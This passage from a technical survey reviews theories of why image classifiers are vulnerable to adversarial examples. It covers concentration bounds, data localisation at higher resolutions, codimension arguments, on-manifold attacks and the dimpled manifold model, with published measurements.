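Shafahi and colleagues proved a bound for the cube of images that covers even perfect classifiers. They count any change that takes an image out of its class's region, so the classifier need not make errors on unaltered images. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, where images spread evenly over the whole cube would have density 1. The bound applies to any class whose region fills at most half the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within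 an l2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This formula includes a correction to a misprint in the exponent by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.

If U is 1, the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. For CIFAR-10 images, a distance of 1 is tiny compared with the average distance of about 22.6 between two random points in the cube. However, images from a class whose density is close to 1 everywhere would look like coloured static. Suppose instead that each colour value varies over only a tenth of its range within a class. The class then fills at most 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 10³⁰⁷². The formula then gives a positive probability only when ε exceeds about 47, which is close to the cube's longest diagonal of about 55.

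The bound is also weak for the most common attacks. The same formula applies in the l-infinity norm, but at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues found sets in the cube that nearly match this behaviour, so a better proof would not improve the bound much.

### Classes that occupy very little volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class lies almost entirely in an exponentially small volume. If a classifier misclassifies at most a fraction δ of images when each can be changed by up to ε in l2 distance, then at least a fraction 1 − δ of one class lies in a set with volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, a similar result holds for every class.

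Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure implies nearly the opposite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised".

The proof concerns the images of a class that keep their classification under every change of size up to ε. These images lie at least ε inside the class's region, so they remain inside when the region is shrunk by ε from every side. In high dimensions, this shrinking removes almost all the volume. For example, reducing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its volume.

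Small volume alone is not enough for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could share the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that few images of any class lie within 2ε of the sets containing the other classes. With this added condition, a robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues prove a similar theorem, and their measurements suggest that image datasets come reasonably close to meeting this condition.

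In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the density has no upper limit, U is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. A flat boundary between the two classes still works well, since only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second can be moved to the boundary by a change of 0.01.

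High dimension therefore does not make adversarial examples inevitable, although training may still fail to find the robust classifier.

### Measuring concentration in real datasets

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate from samples how concentrated actual photographs are. Their method searches for a set that contains a chosen share of the images, representing a classifier's errors, and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If such a set exists, concentration alone cannot force a classifier with that error rate to be more vulnerable than one whose errors are exactly that set.

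Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search by using half-spaces in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They found that concentration permits a robust accuracy above 93% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, compared with an estimate of about 82% from the earlier method. The best network on RobustBench reaches 73.71%.

A simple case shows how the figure can be so high. Suppose the average brightness of photographs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a classifier errs only on the brightest 5%. A change of 8/255 can raise the average brightness by at most 0.031, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The share of images that are misclassified, or could be after such a change, therefore rises from 5% to only about 8%.

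However, no real classifier makes errors like this. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the standard measure does not give a realistic limit on robustness because it ignores the labels. The true limit for CIFAR-10 may be well below 93%. Still, Prescott and colleagues' result is strong evidence that concentration is not the main reason today's CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable.

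### Localisation at higher resolution

CIFAR-10 images are very small, so these measurements don't show what happens as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied this with three datasets: VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food) and ResynthDB (17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator). They shrank large images to make the smaller ones, so the subjects were the same at every resolution.

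To measure localisation, they drew a box around all the images of a class, with its sides parallel to the principal axes of the class. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The volume is therefore e^(−λn), and the geometric mean of the box's sides is e^(−λ). The box has one side per dimension, so its volume is zero unless there are more images than dimensions. The researchers therefore used images of at most 96 by 96 pixels and produced at least 30,000 per class with flips, rotations, crops and other alterations. The table gives the average λ over the classes, and its last column gives λ for each whole dataset.

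| Dataset | 32 pixels a side | 48 | 64 | 96 | Whole dataset at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the mean side of the box falls from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.054 at 96. Neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution, so the box is very thin along most of the added dimensions. The whole datasets are nearly as localised as their classes, which suggests that most of the effect comes from features all the images share.

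The measured values make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues empty. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, so U ≥ e^(λn). Let γ be the mean squared change per colour value, so that ε² = nγ. Substituting both into the bound gives a probability of at least

1 − exp(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)),

or less if U is larger. For large n, this is positive only if πγ is greater than λ. With λ = 2.91, γ would have to exceed 0.93, when turning an all-black image white gives a γ of just 1. With λ = 0.80, it would have to exceed 0.25, and the average for two random points in the cube is only 1/6. Successful attacks typically have a γ of 10⁻⁴ or less. For VegSeed at 96 pixels, n is 27,648, and the bound then says only that the probability is at least 1 minus a number with about 35,000 digits.

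The estimates of λ are rough because each VegSeed class has only 300 original photographs, and altered copies may not vary in all the directions that new photographs would. This would make the boxes too small, especially at higher resolutions. But the conclusion does not depend on precise values, because λ would have to be about 9,000 times smaller than 2.91 for the bound to be informative at a γ of 10⁻⁴.

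### Attacks at four resolutions

Since the theory made no prediction, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured vulnerability. They used images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier added to CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. They trained each design at each resolution without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the inputs, and with a denoiser. Across three datasets, this gave 192 networks. For each network, they used PGD to look for the smallest change that would cause each correctly classified image to be misclassified, then reported the mean squared change that was enough for 90% of those images.

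This figure fell as resolution rose. For the most robust network at each resolution, it was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 on Food-30, 15 times smaller on VegSeed and more than 20 times smaller on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows.

They found the same trend for targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class. On Food-30, targeted attacks needed an average of 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 pixels, and 2.6 times at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio was slightly higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest. They also proved that the ratio should approach 1 in high dimensions, but the proof again assumes that U stays bounded, which their localisation measurements contradict.

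#### Average change or total length

The conclusion depends on how we measure the change. The l2 length is √(nγ), and n rises by a factor of 39, from 12,288 for images 64 pixels wide to 480,000 for images 400 pixels wide. If γ falls by a smaller factor, the l2 length grows. The table converts some of the published figures.

| Dataset and network | γ at 64 pixels | γ at 400 pixels | l2 length at 64 | l2 length at 400 |
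|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP, no defence | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| VegSeed, most robust network | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, most robust network | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust network | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For CLIP on VegSeed, the mean squared change falls tenfold while the l2 length roughly doubles. The l2 length also grows for every other combination of design and defence on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it shrinks for 7 of the 16 combinations. Image generators may differ mainly in fine texture, which is lost when the images are downsized. Networks given the larger images can rely on these faint cues, which an attacker can easily alter.

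Both measures are reasonable. The mean squared change is closer to what a viewer would notice. In the CLIP example, its square root falls from about 0.34 to 0.11 brightness steps, so both changes are far too faint to see. The l2 length measures the distance to the decision boundary in image space, and by that measure most of the boundaries moved farther away.

The l2 length should grow somewhat with image size, as it did for Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues proved that when digits are enlarged by copying pixels, the l2 limit on robustness for all classifiers grows in exact proportion to the image's side length, which is a factor of 6.25 from 64 to 400 pixels. Their other bound, for images spread evenly over the cube, would keep the length constant. For CLIP, the length grows by a factor of 2, which is between these two predictions. Its boundary at 400 pixels is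 therefore farther away in absolute terms but closer relative to the size of the image.

#### CLIP's fixed input size

The CLIP results are also harder to interpret because CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. The lengths 0.15 and 0.29 are correct only if Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the changes before resizing. They describe resizing as a step in preparing the data, so they may have measured the changes afterwards. In that case the length falls from 0.51 to 0.16, and the boundary did come closer. But the number of dimensions would then be the same for both image sizes, so the cause would have to be something else, such as the sharper detail in the larger images.

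If the images were attacked before resizing, the attacker's control over the encoder's input depends on their resolution. With a 64-pixel image, the attacker can change only 12,288 values to influence the encoder's 150,528. If those values controlled a random subspace, the change needed at the encoder would be about 3.5 times as large as with full control, by the √(n/m) rule. The subspace is not random, because enlarged pixels produce only smooth patterns, but the restriction could still explain much of the trend without any change in the network's boundary.

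The other three designs do process more numbers at higher resolutions, so the number of dimensions remains a possible cause. But sharper images also change what a network can learn, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Shafahi and colleagues compared two networks with almost the same number of input dimensions, one trained on CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions) and the other on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136). The CIFAR-10 network was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's photographs.

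Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. Concentration could still matter through the networks' weights, which need not be localised as images are. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this idea to convolutional networks with random weights. Training changes those weights, so the result does not establish whether concentration matters in trained networks.

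## Data of low dimension in a high-dimensional space

Photographs of one class fill too little of image space for the concentration bounds to apply to them. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attributed adversarial examples to how little of image space the images fill. They argued that training images constrain the decision boundary only along the data manifold, while nearly all directions in image space lead off it.

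### The codimension argument

To resist every change up to length ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this region a tube. In ordinary space, the tube around a one-dimensional curve is a three-dimensional solid. If a CIFAR-10 class has 20 dimensions, its tube has all 3,072, and the training images don't vary in the other 3,052. A network can therefore classify the whole manifold correctly and still make errors just beside it.

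This shows that nearby errors are possible, but not that training produces them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that training can leave random starting weights unchanged along directions in which the data do not vary. Enlarged images may have such directions. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that only the network's first layer is trained. Each training step adds a combination of training images to a unit's weights, so it cannot change the part of those weights perpendicular to the data.

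If a share a of the hidden units is active at an image, and ℓ of the d input directions are perpendicular to the data, the gradient in those directions very probably has a length of at least

√(aℓ / 2d).

With half the units active and 97% of the directions unused, this is about 0.49. The 97% is plausible because 98 principal axes account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, although real images vary slightly along the remaining axes. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perpendicular change can flip the answer, but the proof holds only if ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d) for m hidden units. For images of CIFAR-10's size, that allows at most eight units. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the leftover part and make the network more robust in these directions.

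### Two circles in three dimensions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell drew what happens off the manifold in the simplest case they could find:

1. They placed two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in a horizontal plane inside three-dimensional space. Each circle is one class.
2. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units on points from the circles. All these points have height z = 0.
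3. They classified the points of horizontal planes at various heights from −5 to 5, colouring the inner circle's class orange and the outer circle's class blue.
4. They repeated the training 20 times and averaged the colours.
5. They made such a set of cross-sections for two optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights), SGD and Adam, after 25 and 250 passes through the data. A fifth set shows a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point.

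We can work out the nearest-neighbour boundary in advance. For a point at height z and distance ρ from the central axis, the squared distance is (ρ − 1)² + z² to the inner circle and (ρ − 3)² + z² to the outer one. Height adds z² to both, so with dense samples the boundary is a vertical cylinder of radius 2, and every horizontal cross-section looks the same.

The networks have no such rule for extending the boundary upwards. Height is zero in all the training data, so the first-layer weights on height keep their random starting values, as in the proof by Melamed and colleagues. The pictures show the boundaries that different optimisers and training lengths happen to produce where there are no data.

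Only the cross-sections between heights −1 and 1 are directly relevant to robustness. The circles are 2 apart, so no classifier can protect both against changes longer than 1, and at height 5 neither label is clearly right. The averaging also hides the boundary of each network, which is what an attacker must cross. Most importantly, a three-dimensional example has only one direction out of the plane, so it cannot show how weak effects in hundreds of such directions add up.

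Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put the same circles into spaces with up to 501 dimensions. The networks' robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose. The nearest-neighbour classifier made essentially no errors on the same altered points, but those points came from attacks on the networks, so this alone would be a weak test of the classifier. The cylinder argument, which works in any number of dimensions, is a better reason to trust it.

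They also measured how directly the attacks left the circles. The table gives the share of adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, alongside the share expected for random directions.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly tend to leave the manifold at low codimension, but the measurement is nearly useless at high codimension because almost every direction is then close to perpendicular to the manifold.

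### Adding dimensions without information

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that leftover starting weights are the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. If training continues indefinitely, the useful weights grow without limit while the leftover part stays fixed, so its share of the total approaches zero. The mechanism Melamed and colleagues propose therefore depends on training ending after a finite time, as all real training does.

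Haldar and colleagues model the data as clusters, each with a small random offset in the extra dimensions. The network learns these offsets during training, and their effect does not fade. They prove that as the gap between the number of input dimensions and the dimension of the data grows, the off-manifold change that is enough to fool a two-layer network shrinks towards zero in the l-infinity norm and levels off in the l2 norm. The proof assumes well-separated clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another. The offsets also help to tell the clusters apart, so an "off-manifold" attack partly moves a point towards the offsets of the other class.

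In a more direct test on MNIST, they surrounded each digit with a border of uniform grey pixels, which adds dimensions but no information and leaves all distances between images unchanged. A three-pixel border raises the number of dimensions from 784 to 1,156. As the border grew, smaller l2 changes fooled a convolutional network, until the effect levelled off. Changes to the border clearly lie off the data manifold, with no need to estimate it, so this test is some of the best evidence for the codimension argument.

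A second test used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated dimension of the data barely changed, but the networks became more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks as the resolution rose. This is weaker evidence, because the same l-infinity limit allows a larger l2 change in an image with more pixels.

### How many images adversarial training needs

Adversarial training supplies labels for points off the manifold, but only near the training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model it as a method that guarantees the right label within a ball around each training image and guarantees nothing elsewhere. They then ask how many balls are needed to cover the tube around the manifold.

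Balls of radius 1 centred on a grid of 225 training points are enough to cover a flat square with sides of 20. Covering the tube of radius 1 around that square takes at least 191 points in three dimensions, and about 196,000 in 3,072. The number grows because, in high codimension, most of the tube's volume is near its outer edge. A point at the edge is at distance 1 from the square, so it lies outside every ball unless a training point is almost exactly beneath it. For a 20-dimensional manifold the number is impractical, since the tube around even a box with sides of length 1 would need more than 10²⁶ points.

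These huge numbers come from using balls no wider than the tube. If the balls have radius 1 and the tube has radius 0.9, a grid of about 1,100 points covers the tube around the square in any number of dimensions. Training against slightly larger changes than the classifier is meant to resist would therefore avoid most of the problem, if the classes are far enough apart.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for two parallel flat sheets of k dimensions that are 2 units apart, the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier to get the same guarantee. With k = 20, that is at least 1,024 times as many. The ratio depends on the dimension of the data, not on the codimension.

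Networks with adversarial training remained vulnerable on this problem, and more so at higher codimension, although a real network does not behave arbitrarily outside the balls and a single flat boundary would separate the two sheets perfectly. Raising the number of training points from 450 to 1,682 and then 6,498 made the networks more robust, but not as robust as a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. Too few points may not be the only cause, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that a network trained this way had gradients close to zero around the sheets. These gradients weakened the PGD attack used in training, but an attack with steps of fixed length still succeeded.

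Nearest-neighbour classification is an impractical defence for photographs because nobody has sampled their manifolds densely. On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy under l-infinity changes of 0.5 that reduced a robust network's accuracy to 0%, but those changes were designed to fool the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier.

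### No boundary is best in every norm

Even with unlimited data, the best boundary depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the ideal boundary the decision axis and define it as the set of points equally far from the two closest classes. If the two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3, the decision axis in the l2 norm is the sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both classes.

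In the l-infinity norm, points at equal distance from a centre form a cube rather than a sphere. If a cube grows outwards from a point where the inner sphere crosses a coordinate axis, its far corners soon touch the outer sphere, because they extend in every dimension at once. In 3,072 dimensions, this happens when the cube's centre, which lies on the l-infinity decision axis, is only 0.05 from the inner sphere. A classifier with the best possible l-infinity boundary therefore has an l2 margin of at most 0.05 at that point, although a margin of 1 is achievable. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows.

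The theorem concerns the worst points on the sphere. Along the radius through a typical point, the l-infinity boundary is almost as far out as the l2 boundary. But the theorem offers an alternative to the common complaint that adversarial training overfits to one norm. An MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks had only 35% accuracy under l2 attacks. Other researchers attributed this to overfitting, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do.

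### Attacks that stay on the manifold

If adversarial examples come from unconstrained directions off the manifold, an attack that cannot leave the manifold should mostly fail. Such an attack needs a generator, a function that turns a short list of numbers (a latent code) into an image. The attacker finds the code for a photograph and changes the code instead of the pixels, following the gradient back through the classifier and the generator. Every image the attack tries is therefore one the generator can produce.

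Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran this attack on four datasets in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. One was an artificial set of letters from 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known formula, so the manifold was known exactly. The others were handwritten characters (EMNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA). For these three, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate neural generator for each class, which was meant to keep the true label fixed.

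They found on-manifold adversarial examples on all four, although these were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary adversarial changes left the manifold almost at right angles. This last result has the same weakness as the angles for the circles. The letters vary in six continuous ways within 784 dimensions, so a random change would also have about 99.6% of its length off the manifold.

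Their stronger evidence comes from varying the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error and the success of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues therefore treat on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors that the attack finds by searching rather than by chance. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres fit this description. Training on on-manifold examples also improved accuracy on new images, most clearly where the manifold was known.

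#### A test with an exact manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, extended the test to 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves, which a classifier must sort by whether the curve crosses itself. A formula produces each drawing, so the manifold is known exactly and a program can recompute the true label after every change. They trained a network on 66 million drawings.

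| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| On the manifold, most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| On the pixels, l2 length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| On the pixels, l2 length 0.15, network trained with noise | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold removed more than 90% of the errors, and this does not seem to be because the attacks were too small. The program draws each curve from 100 points, so the manifold has at most 200 of the 3,600 dimensions. By the √(n/m) rule for random subspaces, an attack confined to it would need a change at least 4.2 times longer. But the largest on-manifold attack was 256 times the size of the smallest, and attacks did not keep getting stronger as their size increased. Larger attacks often changed the true label or turned the curve into an easier one.

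The remaining errors were mostly on hard cases. Small changes to the latent code could flip the true label of 53% of the drawings that the network misclassified without any attack, compared with 6% of all drawings. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the true boundary than typical drawings, while errors from pixel attacks were not.

Training with noise thickens the manifold in every direction, and on the drawings it worked almost as well as confining the attack. It has helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To explain the difference, Kindermans and Staats point to the number of drawings, about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and to ImageNet's ambiguous labels. The benefit also shrank as the images got larger. When they doubled the height and width of the drawings and kept the change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack was 88.52%.

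### The problem of estimating the manifold

For photographs, no formula says which images belong to the manifold. Kindermans and Staats chose drawings for this reason: lenses and image compression alter real photographs in many ways, and it is unclear which of these alterations count as leaving the manifold. Even its dimension is uncertain. Haldar and colleagues applied three standard estimators to whole datasets:

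| Estimator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Local principal components | 38 | 9 |
| Maximum likelihood | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 14.9 | 31.7 |

The estimators differ even on which dataset has the higher intrinsic dimension. Their estimates all imply a large codimension, which is enough for the general argument but not for deciding whether a particular altered image is on the manifold.

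A learned generator may miss real variation, such as fine texture. An attack that uses this variation then counts as off-manifold although some photographs contain it, and the on-manifold attack looks weaker than it should. The generator may also produce malformed images, and any errors the attack finds on those count as on-manifold. The generators of Stutz and colleagues have ten latent numbers, fewer than any of the estimates for MNIST, so they probably miss some of the ways in which handwriting varies. Stutz and colleagues report that their generators also produced an irregular "A" that does not belong to the true manifold, and many unrealistic faces. They found a weaker link between on-manifold errors and test errors on Fashion-MNIST, and attribute this to the generators.

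Chen and Liu's *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* counts an adversarial example as on-manifold only if it lies exactly on the manifold. This definition works in a proof, but a low-dimensional manifold has no volume in image space, so a little sensor noise would put almost any real photograph outside it. An experiment therefore needs a tolerance for distance from the manifold, and the share of adversarial examples that count as off-manifold depends on that tolerance.

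Defences have run into the same problem. Several used a generator to move each incoming image back to the manifold before classifying it, and attackers broke them. Kindermans and Staats blame the difficulty of learning a good manifold rather than the idea itself. Their explanation is plausible given their results on drawings, but it also means that a failed defence cannot count against the theory and that a success with one generator supports it only modestly. To show how much the result of an on-manifold attack depends on the generator, researchers could repeat the attack with several independently trained generators and report how far each one's reconstructions are from the original photographs.

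## The dimpled manifold model

A high codimension leaves room for errors beside the data manifold, but we cannot predict from it where training will put the decision boundary. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021, revised 2022) proposed that the boundary runs very close to the manifold and nearly parallel to it, bending slightly to one side or the other around each group of images.

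### Clinging and dimpling

Shamir and colleagues illustrate the dimpled manifold model with a flat, horizontal sheet of images halfway up a three-dimensional cube. Patches of two classes are spread over the sheet. The boundary between the classes is a second sheet that passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Vertical walls that cut the first sheet wherever the class changes would also separate the classes. Shamir and colleagues want this picture to replace the familiar one, in which the images of each class form a separate cluster and the boundary passes halfway between the two.

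Training produces this sheet in two phases. The first, the clinging phase, brings the boundary closer to the data. A network with random weights has a randomly placed boundary, which may pass well above a region containing both classes. The network then gives every image in the region the same label, so it misclassifies one class. Training lowers the boundary over the misclassified images and leaves it alone over the rest. If the boundary starts below the images, training raises it. In the second phase, dimpling, further small corrections push the boundary past each misclassified group. Shamir and colleagues compare the process to shaping a thin metal sheet with many light hammer blows.

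The model also requires the scores to change steeply in the vertical direction. Let x be a position along the data and z the height above it, and suppose the score of the first class minus that of the second is h(x) + sz, where s is the vertical slope. The boundary is where this difference is zero, at height

z = −h(x)/s.

Suppose groups of the two classes alternate every 0.2 along a line, with h equal to 1 at the centre of one group and −1 at the centre of the next. The boundary ranges from 0.5 below the line to 0.5 above it when s = 2, but stays within 0.05 of the line when s = 20. Both boundaries cross the line at the same points, so they classify all the data identically, but with the second, every image is within 0.05 of an adversarial example.

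Shamir and colleagues argue that a steep vertical slope makes training easier because the boundary can bend more gently. The formula makes this doubtful, because z is zero on the line, so the vertical slope does not affect the score there or help to fit the data. The boundary is flatter when s = 20, but the score still has to change from 1 to −1 over the same distance along the line.

### Tiny changes that look like noise

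If the boundary is just below or above every image, the shortest way to change the network's classification is to move perpendicular to the manifold. This does not require the classes to be finely interwoven. In Shamir and colleagues' example, real photographs of cats and guacamole lie on the manifold, and just below the cats is a large region of images that the network labels guacamole, although they look like cats and no camera would produce them.

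Early in his MIT talk *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir raises the puzzle of why almost any cat image is close to images that the classifier labels as cars, planes and frogs. A three-dimensional picture cannot show why this happens. With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own boundary. Shamir and colleagues suggest that each boundary also has its own "up" direction, roughly at right angles to the others. Image space has enough dimensions for many such directions.

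Under the dimpled manifold model, the change that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole does not look like guacamole because it is at right angles to the direction that leads to real guacamole photographs. For an image with n colour values, a typical such direction, scaled to length one, has components of about 1/√n, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, and looks like faint static. Shamir and colleagues also attribute the noisy look partly to the choice of norm. An l-infinity attack changes every colour value by about the same amount, however little it matters to the classification, so the change looks like even noise. An l2 attack makes larger changes around the object, which form a halo along its outline. The noisy look is therefore weak evidence for the model.

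### Deeper dimples

In the model, adversarial training adds a second image beside each training image, shifted perpendicular to the manifold. If the boundary is ε away, the attack moves the image by about 2ε, so that it ends up ε beyond the boundary. The dimple must become about 2ε deeper to include the new image. The attack moves images of the two classes in opposite directions, so the altered images do not fill the gap between the classes. But deeper dimples take longer to form, and the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring groups of images and may miss small groups. Shamir and colleagues give these as the reasons robust networks are harder to train and less accurate on unaltered images.

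Under the dimpled manifold model, a robust network has deeper dimples than a standard network, but its boundary is otherwise much the same. Deeper dimples would also explain why attacks on robust networks often produce changes that resemble the target class. In the example above, h changes by 10 per unit of distance between the two groups, so with s = 20 the gradient points 63° away from the line. Reducing s to 2 makes the dimples ten times deeper and brings the gradient to within 11° of the line, so it points mostly towards real images of the other class.

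Measurements of robust networks do not fit well with the idea that adversarial training changes only the depth of the dimples. Paiton and colleagues found that it makes the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images, whereas deeper dimples should make the boundary bend more sharply. Ding and colleagues found that margins still varied widely between images after adversarial training, so the depth is also very uneven.

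### Drawings of a line and a plane

Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on two problems simple enough to draw in full. In the first, all the training points lie on the line y = 0.5 in a square. In the second, they lie on the plane z = 0.5 in a cube. The network had 4,000 ReLU units in one hidden layer and trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data).

The drawings show the boundary at several epochs. It first moves towards the line or plane, then develops dimples around the points of each class. Arrows mark the gradient direction at each training point, and nearly all are close to perpendicular to the data. Because the drawings cover the whole space, they are good evidence that training can produce a dimpled boundary that clings to the data.

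The drawings are much weaker evidence about images. Like the circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, they have only one spare dimension, and in the drawings that dimension is a special case. Training changes a unit's weights by adding combinations of training points. Every point on the line has y = 0.5, so training can change the weight on height, and the network can learn a steep vertical slope. If the data lay in a flat plane with 3,000 spare dimensions, by the same reasoning training could change the first-layer weights along at most one of them, the direction from the origin to the nearest point of the plane. Along the other 2,999, the weights would keep their random starting values, apart from any shrinkage from weight decay. The drawings therefore show the only kind of spare direction in which such a network can learn a steep slope.

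The arrangement of the classes also affects the boundary. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to their work on added dimensions, includes similar drawings for two cases. When the classes overlapped along the manifold, the boundary kept changing shape long after the network reached 100% accuracy. When they did not overlap, the boundary quickly settled into a stable shape that depended only on the on-manifold direction.

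### Boundary distance during training

Nobody can draw the whole decision boundary in image space, so Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary while a ResNet-50 was training. The distance fell rapidly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. They interpret the fall as clinging and the fluctuation as dimpling.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* notes that the decision boundary was already close to the images before training, because a random boundary in high dimensions is likely to pass near the data. Clinging therefore accounts for a much smaller movement than the drawings show. Boundary tilting or a general rise in steepness would also bring the boundary closer. A more specific test would measure the distance to the same boundary from points far from the manifold, such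 as photographs with shuffled pixels. If the boundary approached those points just as fast, it would not be clinging to the manifold in particular. The second phase is also hard to interpret, because growing dimples should move the boundary away from the images, but the average distance did not clearly rise.

### Splitting the changes with an autoencoder

Shamir and colleagues also tested whether adversarial changes are perpendicular to the manifold of natural images. They estimated this manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k latent numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They altered each latent number slightly and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. These k changes span a flat subspace that approximates the manifold near the image. They then found an l2 adversarial change with PGD and split it into a part inside this subspace (on-manifold) and the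 remainder (off-manifold).

One measure, R, is the length of the whole change divided by the length of its on-manifold part. A large R means the change is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A second experiment compared the distance needed by an unrestricted attack with the distance needed when each step had to stay inside the subspace.

Like the angles measured for the circles, both numbers mean little without a random baseline. Shamir and colleagues point out that R is about √(n/k) for a random change. The √(n/m) rule implies that an attack confined to a random k-dimensional subspace needs a change about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted attack does.

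| Dataset | k | R | Distance of the on-manifold attack, relative to the unrestricted one | Random baseline for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 6.5 |

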